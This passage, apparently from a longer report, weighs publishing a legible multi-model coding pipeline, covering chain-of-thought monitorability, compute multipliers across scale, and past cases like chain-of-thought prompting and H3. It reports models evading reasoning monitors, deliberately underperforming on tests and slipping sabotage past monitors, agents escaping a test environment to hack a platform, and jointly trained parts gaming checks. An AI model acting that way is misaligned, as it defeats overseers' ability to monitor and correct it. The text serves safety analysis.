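Developers have since made reasoning models the standard approach. They use reinforcement learning to train these models to write a long chain of thought before answering, and reward them mostly for the answer. Habryka was right about how important this training would become, and Christiano's guess that it would add little looks wrong. But the training rewarded models for thinking at length in writing, which Christiano had bet would be valuable.

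### Can people still read the reasoning?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why people can often monitor a model through its written reasoning. The first is necessity. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token, so to carry out a longer chain of dependent steps it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

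A monitor can rely more on a model's written reasoning when the model needs to write it to do the task, because the model can't easily stop. But people still may not be able to understand the writing, and it may leave out relevant reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that further reinforcement learning could make the writing drift from legible English. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks good could make that reasoning less honest, and new designs might let a model reason at length without writing anything.

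One of their co-authors was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

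Financial Express reports figures from the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. OpenAI asked models to alter their reasoning in particular ways. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Some successful simulated attacks contained only commands to tools, with no written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to its system card.

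Most of the evidence comes from tests where researchers told Astra to hide. OpenAI saw no sign that it concealed messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also judged Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many serious warnings. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would also raise fewer warnings if that reasoning revealed less.

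Habryka predicted that written reasoning would become a worse guide to what the model was doing, and on easier tasks it has. Christiano also predicted this for questions of any fixed difficulty, because a better model can answer them in a single step. But he expected models to keep writing out their reasoning on the hardest problems, and so far they do. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra cannot yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems.

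It is unclear whether this will last, because developers can change the design as well as the training. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times and can therefore do more reasoning before they write anything. The experts it quotes worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Pachocki called the original report confused but gave no details, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

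If large models become harder to read, a pipeline that people can read becomes more attractive. But its builders will feel the same pressure to train for results, even if its notes become less readable.

### Harm that no single part reveals

A system can also cause harm that doesn't show up in any of its parts. Suppose a user of the invented pipeline complains that a website rejects long passwords. The first model lists "accept passwords of any length" as a requirement. The second finds the line that sets the limit, the third removes it, and the fourth confirms that long passwords now work. An engineer would approve each step. But the limit also stopped attackers from overloading the server with enormous passwords, and none of the messages show this because nobody mentioned it.

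Models trained together can also adapt to each other in ways that raise their scores without improving the work. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes agents that write success criteria before they hand over a sub-task. The criteria and the solutions could adapt to each other in this way if training rewarded both for the same final result, so the method trains the criteria on a separate signal. In the invented pipeline, the same could happen to the third and fourth models if the group trained them together. The checker might come to favour the kind of explanation the third model tends to write.

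Large numbers of copies are also a danger, even if no single copy exceeds human ability. Leahy says in an interview with Clearer Thinking that a thousand ruthless copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could probably destroy the world, or at least start a world war. The example is extreme, but it is a reason not to assume that keeping each part at human level keeps the whole system there. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which Infobae describes as a kind of swarm, got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

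The usual reply is that legible systems at least make such behaviour easier to find. Engineers can test the whole pipeline, reread the messages after a failure, and add a part that checks for what went wrong. The Hugging Face case supports this to some extent. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an investigation into it, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought. Those records helped after the attack. Finding a fault like the missing password limit requires testing the finished website, because the messages contain nothing suspicious.

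### Removing the limits

Christiano's argument assumes that people run the system as its builders intended. Leahy didn't assume this even about his own company's design. In his interview with Clearer Thinking, he called it "a bounded system" and said it was no solution to alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what people want. He said that if a user asked an aligned system to shoot them in the foot, it would refuse and bring them flowers, whereas his would take off the whole leg. The limits keep the system safe only while its users respect them, as in his example of the AutoGPT-style loop.

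The secrecy he wanted could protect a system that only its builders run while they use it to research another system that nobody could misuse, but it can't protect a system whose design they have published.

Some limits are harder to remove than others, which partly answers this concern. In the hypothetical pipeline, the rule that an engineer must approve each change is a line in the scaffold, and anyone with the code can delete it. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is in its weights, so it remains when the loop runs unsupervised, though anyone with the weights can retrain the model. A lack of ability is the hardest limit to remove. If the small models have little knowledge of how to break into networks, removing the engineer doesn't add any.

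The single large model also has limits that can be removed, and its owner may run it in the same loop. So the objection defeats the safety case only if these changes make the pipeline lose more of its safety than the large model does. This can easily happen, because a legible system may get most of its safety from its scaffold.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

The first request is a comparison at equal capability. The group should choose a single model that makes about as many correct repairs as the pipeline, give it the same tools, and have the same people check both sets of repairs for harmful changes without knowing which system made which. The test also has to be large enough. If the pipeline makes no harmful changes in 300 repairs, its true rate could still be about 1%, so finding none in 38 repairs is very weak evidence of safety. Some tasks should let both systems pass by cheating,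 for instance with a test that only checks whether the program finishes.

The second is evidence that the readable steps cause the output. Besides rewording the notes or swapping them, engineers can plant a mistake in one and see whether it appears in the final change. If the pipeline still makes the right repair, either a later model caught the mistake or the note never mattered, and engineers should be able to tell which from the later messages. They can also remove the notes and see which bugs the pipeline still fixes, since the notes are a weak safeguard for work it can do without them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy check in which another language model rates written reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains what a reader would need to reach the same answer). Well-written notes can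 score highly on both without having guided the repair, so this check can't replace the others. Engineers should repeat these tests whenever the group retrains a model.

The third is a record of how the system behaves without its limits. In a sealed test environment, the group should stop requiring the engineer's approval, let the pipeline choose its next task and leave it running. Suppose it then repairs 47 bugs instead of 38 and alters six files that no complaint mentioned. The nine extra repairs would give a careless user a reason to remove the limits, and the six files would be a first measure of the harm. The group should run the same test on the single large model, because the pipeline may have been safer than that model only while an engineer was approving its changes.

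## Measuring how much of the gain carries over to the largest models

Suppose the invented research group recalculates its compute multiplier after correcting the pipeline's results, and again gets eight for a model with 8 billion parameters. A company that owns one of the largest models would apply the method with thousands of times as much training compute. At that scale, the multiplier might be far higher than eight, or the method might give no gain at all. The group can't afford to train a model close to that size, but measuring the multiplier at several smaller sizes would give it some idea of which outcome to expect.

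### A multiplier that depends on scale

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls the compute multiplier the "compute-equivalent gain" and calculates it as C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model that uses the method and C′ is the training compute a model without the method would need to do equally well.

Davidson and colleagues used this to compare ways of improving a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to use a calculator or having it write out its reasoning. They worked only from published results. Most of the methods were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. They calculated each multiplier at the scale the original researchers had used, and said it was unclear how the gains would change with more training compute.

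To describe that change, the multiplier can be written as a function of C:

m(C) = m₀ × (C/C₀)^g

Here m₀ is the multiplier at a reference amount of compute C₀. The multiplier grows with compute if g is positive, shrinks if g is negative, and stays the same if g is zero. With g = 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by about 26%.

To estimate g, the invented group trains new models with 1, 8 and 64 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter. This keeps the test affordable, because it takes much less text than the 15 trillion tokens used to train the group's original model. Parameters and tokens both grow eightfold from one size to the next, so compute grows 64-fold. The table shows two results the group might get, with the last two rows extrapolated.

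| Training compute (calculations) | Model | Multiplier in case A | Multiplier in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 billion parameters | 16 | 4 |
| 7.7 × 10²¹ | 8 billion parameters | 8 | 8 |
| 4.9 × 10²³ | 64 billion parameters | 4 | 16 |
| 3.1 × 10²⁵ | extrapolated | 2 | 32 |
| 2.0 × 10²⁷ | extrapolated | 1 | 64 |

Each 64-fold increase in compute halves the multiplier in case A (g = −1/6) and doubles it in case B (g = 1/6). A team that tests only the 8-billion-parameter model measures a multiplier of eight in both cases, so it can't tell whether its method will give the largest developers no benefit or the equivalent of 64 times their training compute.

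The carry-over, the share of the gain that remains at the larger scale, is easiest to calculate with logarithms:

carry-over = log m(C at the largest scale) / log m(C at the tested scale)

A multiplier of eight is three doublings and a multiplier of two is one, so in case A a third of the gain remains at 3.1 × 10²⁵ calculations and none remains at 2.0 × 10²⁷. In case B the carry-over at those points is 167% and 200%. Dividing one multiplier by the other would be simpler, but it would give a carry-over of one eighth in the last row of case A, where no gain remains.

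### Gains that grow and gains that fade

The clearest evidence of a growing gain comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which compares the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of it. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, which is tiny by current standards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to predict text moderately well, and 29 times as much to predict it better.

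Their fitted curves give a value for g. Prediction error above an unavoidable minimum falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute C′ that grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The multiplier C′/C then grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 2.4 times larger.

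Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested were small and worth about the same at every size. Undoing four changes that developers had made to the Transformer since 2017 increased the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33 and barely altered the slope of the curve. The researchers extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the switch to the Transformer and from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, both of which become more valuable with scale. At 10¹⁶ calculations, the gain over the same period might be only about twentyfold. If this is right, developers with the most compute have gained far more from published research than small groups have.

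Other methods may become less valuable with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper claiming that filtering poor text out of the training data helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) suggest that this is because a small model has little capacity, so its builders must choose its training data carefully, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still benefit. Using up to 10¹⁹ calculations per model, they found that improvements in public training data between 2019 and 2025 were worth a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for improvements in model design and training. They warn that the data improvements might matter less for larger models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who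 helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

The sign of g may be clearer than its size. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ. One puts it at sevenfold with 10²² calculations and the other at twentyfold with 10²⁰.

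There is much less evidence about scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues note that many improvements made after training, including chain of thought, work better with large models or only work with them. But a scaffold that catches a weak model's mistakes could easily help weak models more than large ones. For the invented pipeline, this research doesn't justify assuming a value of g without a test.

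### The test

The group can estimate g in six steps:

1. Measure the multiplier at three or more sizes, spread as widely as the budget allows.
2. Compare the method with the best current way of building a single model, tuned separately at each size.
3. Give both sides the same amount of computation per task when they run.
4. Choose tasks that are neither nearly always solved nor nearly always failed at any of the sizes.
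5. Remove parts of the method, one at a time and in combination (these tests are called ablations).
6. Repeat the runs and report an error bar on g.

A straight line always fits results from two model sizes perfectly, even if the real relationship is curved. Testing a third size gives the group a chance to notice the curve.

Badly tuned baselines make a method look better than it is. Gundlach and colleagues tried training a small LSTM with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, using settings recommended by earlier research. The LSTM's error was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. If they had kept those settings, the Transformer's advantage would have looked larger. Poor tuning can also distort g. Tuning takes more compute for larger models, so a group may tune the baseline well at 1 billion parameters and carelessly at 64 billion. The method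 will then seem to improve with scale because the baseline got worse.

The baseline should also be up to date. If researchers compare successive mixture-of-experts models with an LSTM, the multiplier grows by about 63% a year as the models get bigger. Under Gundlach and colleagues' assumptions, the multiplier stays at two when the same models are compared with an ordinary Transformer. A company that already uses Transformers gains nothing from the growing advantage over LSTMs. The invented group should therefore compare its pipeline with a single model that can reason at length and run a program's tests, because the largest developers already have such models.

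A training multiplier can leave out the extra compute a method needs at run time. In one method that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a second model rates 100 candidate answers and submits the best. On a mathematics benchmark, this was worth more than 26 times the training compute, but it took about 200 times as much compute to run. Giving each model the same amount of compute at run time prevents this problem, but a larger model then gets fewer tokens. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with eight times the training compute has about 2.8 times as many parameters, so each token it writes takes about 2.8 times as much compute, and it should get roughly a third as many tokens.

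The choice of tasks matters because scores flatten out near 0% and 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model this with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (capability − difficulty)))

where α determines how steeply the score rises. Two models that differ greatly in ability can both score almost 100% on an easy benchmark, or zero on a hard one. If the test bugs are so easy that a 64-billion-parameter model repairs nearly all of them unaided, the pipeline can't add much at that size, and case B will look like case A. Bugs that are too hard for the smallest model cause the opposite error, because the method seems useless at 1 billion parameters and therefore seems to improve from there.

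Ablations can show that one part of a method becomes more useful as models grow, even when the method's overall multiplier falls. Suppose the pipeline's multiplier follows case A and comes from two parts. The checking model contributes factors of 16, 4 and 1 at the three sizes, because larger models make fewer mistakes that it can catch. Dividing the work into four tasks contributes factors of 1, 2 and 4. Multiplied together, they give the 16, 8 and 4 of case A, so the method appears to become less useful as models grow. But a developer could drop the checker and keep the division of work. If its trend continued, this part alone would give a multiplier of 8 at 3.1 × 10²⁵ calculations and 16 at 2.0 × 10²⁷. A falling multiplier for a whole method therefore doesn't show that the largest developers have nothing to gain from it.

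Multiplying the gains of separate parts usually overstates their combined gain, so the group should also remove parts in combination. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but all the changes together were worth only 7.9. They compare removing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car may run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, which makes the new engine look more important than it was. Patel and Han's factors of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to about 44, but the joint improvement they found was 1.57-fold a year, or about fifteenfold over the six years.

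Their experiment is a good example for a small group to follow. They used five compute budgets and, for their scaling curves, trained at least three copies of each model, each with a different random starting point. They calculated error bars for the multipliers by simulating the whole procedure many times. Some results were still erratic. The training recipe for a model called NeoX did better than GPT-2's at every budget except the largest, where it did worse. Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmark. Without repeated runs, a group might easily mistake a result like that for a gain that disappears with scale.

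### Swapping in a larger model

The group can test a scaffold on a large model without training one. In a component swap, it replaces a small model inside the pipeline with a much larger one and leaves the rest unchanged. It should do this in each of the four places separately, then in all four together, and compare the results with those of the large model working alone with the same tools and running budget.

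Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model repairs 20 bugs out of 100 alone and 38 in the pipeline, while a large commercial model repairs 85 alone and 93 when it fills all four places in the pipeline. The small model repairs 18 more bugs and the large one only eight more, but the odds of a repair (successes divided by failures) rise by nearly the same factor, 2.45 for the small model and 2.34 for the large one.

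Odds are useful here because nobody can measure C′ for the largest model, which would require an even larger model without the method. Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. With their S-shaped curve, this means that multiplying the odds by a given factor always corresponds to the same compute multiplier. On that assumption, the carry-over is log 2.34 / log 2.45, or about 95%, and the multiplier has fallen only from eight to about seven. A difference of eight in 100 could be partly luck, so the group would need several hundred bugs to be confident.

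A disappointing swap is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the group wrote its prompts for small models and a large model may do better with different ones. The large model's owner could also train it to use the scaffold, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 8-billion-parameter model. The result of a quick swap is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate of what the owner could achieve.

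The swap can also disclose the method if the group uses a commercial model over the internet, because the provider receives every prompt. Four prompts sent in a regular order, each containing the previous model's notes, show how the pipeline divides the work and what it checks, even if the scaffold's code never leaves the group's computers. The provider may be one of the few companies that train the largest models, and its employees could read the logs even if it promises not to train on customers' data. The group can avoid this disclosure by running a large open-weight model on its own machines, or reduce it by sending the provider only one component's calls. It should do the cheaper tests first, and use a provider's model only if the result could change its decision about publication.

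### Extending the line

Even a careful test leaves a wide range of possibilities for the largest models. Suppose the three multipliers in case B each have a standard error of a factor of 1.5. The standard error on g is then

log 1.5 / (√2 × log 64) ≈ 0.07

so g has a 95% range of about 0.03 to 0.30. The predicted multiplier at 3.1 × 10²⁵ calculations is 32, but the range runs from about 10 to 110. In case A the prediction is 2 and the range is about 0.6 to 7, which includes both a method that does harm and one that keeps nearly all its value. These ranges apply only one step beyond the largest model tested, and they assume that the relationship really is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

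Gundlach and colleagues' historical total has the same problem. They varied the gap between the Transformer's and LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ calculations fixed. Their estimate of the total gain, originally 3,360-fold, then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Epoch AI is also sceptical of extrapolating from such small experiments to models roughly 100,000 times larger, because the way gains depend on scale may itself change with scale.

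The rule for dividing compute between model size and training text may be an example. Researchers published one rule in 2020, known as Kaplan after its lead author, and a better one, known as Chinchilla, in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from using the better rule. It gives a multiplier of about 1.5 at 10¹⁷ calculations, 1.07 at 10¹⁸ and 1.01 at 10¹⁹, so a team that tested the new rule at those three sizes would conclude that its advantage was disappearing. But the formula gives 3.4 at 10²² and about 7 at 10²³. Although these figures are calculated from fitted curves and assume that developers followed the older rule exactly, they show how three well-spaced tests could mislead a team about even the direction of the trend.

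Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances couldn't simply be scaled up from smaller versions and needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A small group could therefore underestimate the kind of method that would help the largest developers most.

### How fast training becomes more efficient anyway

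Other researchers keep finding ways to reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The group can judge its own multiplier against the rate of this progress, since an eightfold gain matters more if the field would otherwise take three years to achieve it than if it would take six months. But estimates of the rate vary widely.

| Estimate | What it covers | Reduction in compute per year | Stated range | Time for an eightfold reduction |
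|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | public recipes and data, at 10¹⁹ calculations | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | 4.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues | the most capable models, excluding distilled ones | 6× | 1–50× | 14 months |
| Epoch AI | all training, as a best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 11 months |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | catching up with earlier models, as an overall view | 20× | 2–200× | 8 months |

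Ho and colleagues estimated how much capability rises with compute alone, a slope they call k, from groups of Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. They attributed any further improvement in the most capable models to better algorithms and data. With an average k of 0.168 and a further improvement of 0.297 capability units a year, compute requirements fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The average k came from only 12 models in three groups, and the slope varied between groups. The annual factor is about 20 with the Llama 3.1 slope and about four with the Llama 2 slope.

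Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a more direct method. For each score on a popular index of AI ability, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a trend line through them over time. The compute needed to reach a given score fell sixteenfold a year by the median of these lines and nearly sixtyfold by a weighted average. The lines ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, partly because some rested on only two or three models. Scher's overall estimate of twentyfold a year also takes other research into account.

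The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that someone else has already achieved. He kept distilled models in the data because developers can do this by distilling the earlier model. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, which is better for measuring carry-over because the owner of the largest model has no stronger model to copy. Scher also used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, without counting the computation needed to run it. This makes recent models appear to need less training computation, partly because they do more of their computation during use.

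Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, raised further objections in the comments on Scher's post. He argued that newer models' scores may be inflated, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks and test questions end up in training data. He also suspected that two unusually expensive models were responsible for the high figures, but withdrew that objection after Scher removed them and still got sixteenfold for the median and 44-fold for the average. Shah agreed that threefold a year, a common earlier estimate based on the main training run alone, was too low for catching up. Their forecasts for the following year were similar, at twentyfold for Scher and about thirteenfold for Shah.

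Agreement between estimates can also be misleading when they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three well-known estimates of roughly three- to fourfold improvement a year and argues that two concern the cost of training, while the third concerns the cost of running a model. The post attributes that third improvement mostly to distillation.

Most of these estimates also assume the same rate of progress at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the annual improvement comes from using old ideas with more compute, and a developer whose compute stayed fixed would see less improvement. Patel and Han's much lower figure fits this explanation because they worked with very small models. However, they also left out synthetic data and improvements made after the main training run.

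For the largest models, six- to tenfold a year is probably the most useful range, though the true rate could easily be outside it. At that rate, an eightfold gain that carried over in full would equal about a year of ordinary progress. The twofold gain at 3.1 × 10²⁵ calculations in case A would equal about four months, and the 32-fold gain in case B would equal between 18 months and two years.

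## What happened to earlier methods once they were known

Using tests on small models, the invented research group can estimate the gains for the largest ones only within a wide range. Earlier methods offer another kind of evidence, because researchers have already published them and tried some on models of very different sizes. For each method, the group would want to know its purpose, what its inventors disclosed, who used it, and how much it helped small and large models.

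### Chain of thought

At the start of 2022, language models were still bad at word problems that took several steps. Developers could train them on worked solutions, but good solutions were expensive to write in large numbers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) described a cheaper method. Prompts usually gave a model a few example questions with their answers, followed by a new question. The Google researchers added the working to each example. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the answer explains that the cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. After about eight such examples, a large model writes out its own working before it answers.

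The paper disclosed everything, including the full prompts. The method required no training, so anyone who could send text to a large model could use it the same day.

Wei and colleagues tested it on models from several families. The table gives results for a set of school-level word problems. The last column shows how the odds of a correct answer changed when the examples showed the working.

| Model | Parameters | Correct without working | Correct with working | Odds multiplied by |
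|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | 0.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | 4.8 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | 4.0 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | 6.1 |

The small models did slightly worse with the method, writing fluent but illogical reasoning and often never reaching an answer. A group with only 8-billion-parameter models, like the invented group, would have concluded that the method was useless and that publishing it could do no harm. But the method tripled the largest PaLM model's score. Wei and colleagues say that nobody could have predicted this just by extrapolating from small models.

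The researchers also tested which part of the method mattered. When a model wrote a row of dots instead of showing its working, it did about as well as with no working, so the extra computation alone didn't explain the gain. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either. The gain was largest on hard problems with several steps, and small or negative on problems that needed only one step. If they had tested only easy problems, they would have missed most of the gain, even with a 540-billion-parameter model.

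The sizes in the table are less useful for judging today's models. Wei and colleagues found that the method generally helped only at around 100 billion parameters, but that threshold depended on how people trained models in 2022, and developers have since trained much smaller models to reason in writing. A carry-over measured on one generation of models may therefore be wrong for the next.

Developers of the largest models took up the idea, since reasoning models are now standard. It's much less clear that they needed the paper. Wei and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which a model solved mathematics problems through written steps, and work from 2021 in which models predicted a program's output line by line. Christiano wrote in 2023 that people had found chain of thought several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3.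 He thinks it didn't spread then because few people had access to the model and the method didn't yet work very well. If he is right, OpenAI already knew about the method, and the paper mostly informed people elsewhere.

### Extra computation for each answer

Chain of thought makes a model do more work on each answer. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked how far this extra work could replace a larger model. One of their motives, close to the invented group's, was that small models on people's own devices might do jobs that would otherwise need a model in a data centre.

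The researchers, at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind, tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 high-school math competition problems. They tried two ways of using the extra computation. In one, the model revised its answer repeatedly. In the other, it produced many partial solutions, and a second model, called a verifier, scored each step so that the search could continue from the best ones. Both methods needed special training. Even after training, the revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the researchers had to pick the best answer from the whole series instead of taking the last.

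Easy problems benefited most from revision, and harder ones from a mixture of revision and fresh attempts. Snell and colleagues chose the mixture according to difficulty and matched the simpler method of generating many answers and keeping the best, using as little as a quarter of the computation.

They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters, and gave both the same total computation over their lifetimes. The larger model costs M times as much to train on the same text, and M times as much each time it writes a token. Each token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use. If the small model spends everything it saves on its answers, it can multiply its computation per answer by

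M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

where R is the number of tokens people will ever ask it to write in ordinary use, divided by the number it read in training. With M = 14, the three values of R that the researchers tested give very different allowances.

| R | Use of the model | Computation the small model can spend on an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | light | 258 times the usual amount |
| 0.79 | moderate | 63 times |
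| 22 | heavy | 16 times |

The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems and under light use, while the larger one was often better on hard problems and under heavy use. Extra computation barely helped the small model on the very hardest problems. The method helps with problems a model can already solve some of the time, but does little for those it almost never solves.

Two details make the result less favourable to small models than it sounds. The researchers sorted the problems by difficulty using 2,048 attempts at each one, and didn't count the computation those attempts took. More importantly for whether the method carries over to large models, the larger model answered only once. The comparison therefore shows that a small model using the method can catch up with a large one that doesn't use it, although owners of large models do use it.

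ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of grid puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of how one grid turns into another, then has to apply the same rule to a new grid. AI systems went from solving almost none of these puzzles to solving about as many as people do. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, attributes this to a shift from ever more training towards computation during use. It gives the average online worker's score on the public puzzles as 77%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

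Snell and colleagues also point out that the owner of the largest model can gain twice by letting it work on problems for a long time, then training it on the results so that it reaches similar answers more quickly. Unlike ordinary distillation, this needs no stronger model to copy. If the owner of the invented pipeline could use it to produce good bug repairs for training, a company could do the same with a much larger model in the four places.

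The paper appeared in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. OpenAI must have been working on the model well before then, so the paper can't have led to it.

### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

Google employees helped develop both methods. The dilemma applies more directly when safety researchers publish work meant to make models easier to understand, and others use it to make models more capable. The best-known example began with Anthropic's research on induction heads.

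An attention head is a part of a Transformer that weights earlier tokens by relevance. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely to be predicted next. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Their work explained existing models and proposed no new design.

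Researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo found a use for it within months. Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every token with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the work. A state space model avoids this by carrying a compressed memory from one token to the next, but such models were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two toy tasks to find out why. In the first, the model has to remember which token followed a special marker. In the second, called associative recall, the model is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a" again, and has to output "2".

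| Two-layer model | Marker task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (a state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated state spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The researchers concluded from these failures that state space models could not remember a token that follows a particular event or compare tokens across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part keeps a short queue of recent tokens, so it can register that the previous token was "a". Another part can hold a value for the rest of the text. By multiplying signals together, the layer stores the "2" only because it came after "a", and outputs it only when "a" appears again.

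The new layer, H3, also helped with real text. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Among models with about 125 million parameters, H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 for gated state spaces and 20.6 for a Transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the Transformer.

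But a hybrid of attention and gated state spaces, the older layer that had failed both toy tasks, scored 19.8. Most of the other hybrid's advantage over the Transformer was therefore achievable without the idea from interpretability, probably because the two attention layers already provided the abilities that gated state spaces lacked. The idea made a large difference only in models without attention.

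Fu and colleagues trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The hybrids had lower perplexity than Transformers of the same size, did better on most tasks in a standard set, and generated text 2.4 times as fast. The researchers could train models that large partly because they had also found a faster way to run state space models on modern chips, which was unrelated to induction heads.

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) introduced a second design, which replaced attention altogether. They were guided by a larger set of toy tasks, also based on interpretability research. With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute, a compute multiplier of 1.25. At the rate of six- to tenfold a year suggested earlier for the largest models, that would equal about five or six weeks of ordinary progress. Hyena's speed advantage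 depends more on the length of the text than on the size of the model. The new layer was twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and 100 times as fast at 64,000.

Safety researchers argued about the two papers on the Alignment Forum in 2023. One wrote that the worry about interpretability had been mostly theoretical until then. He thought these designs would probably not speed up AI much, since they were unlikely to become the standard, but that they showed that understanding a system can also help people improve it. Another thought that interpretability had so far inspired more attempts to improve capabilities than to make models safer, because capabilities are easier to improve and more people work on them. A third replied that researchers had credited interpretability with earlier advances, but that none he knew of had reached the best models or kept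 its advantage as models grew. He added that a few harmless cases prove little, because one lasting advance could still matter a great deal.

The measurements mostly support him. Interpretability guided both designs, but the gains were modest and no one has published a comparison at the scale of the largest models. Tri Dao, one of H3's lead authors, later helped design Mamba, another state space model, and other researchers have since built many hybrids of Mamba and attention. The companies that train the largest models rarely disclose their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them uses a descendant of H3.

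### AutoGPT

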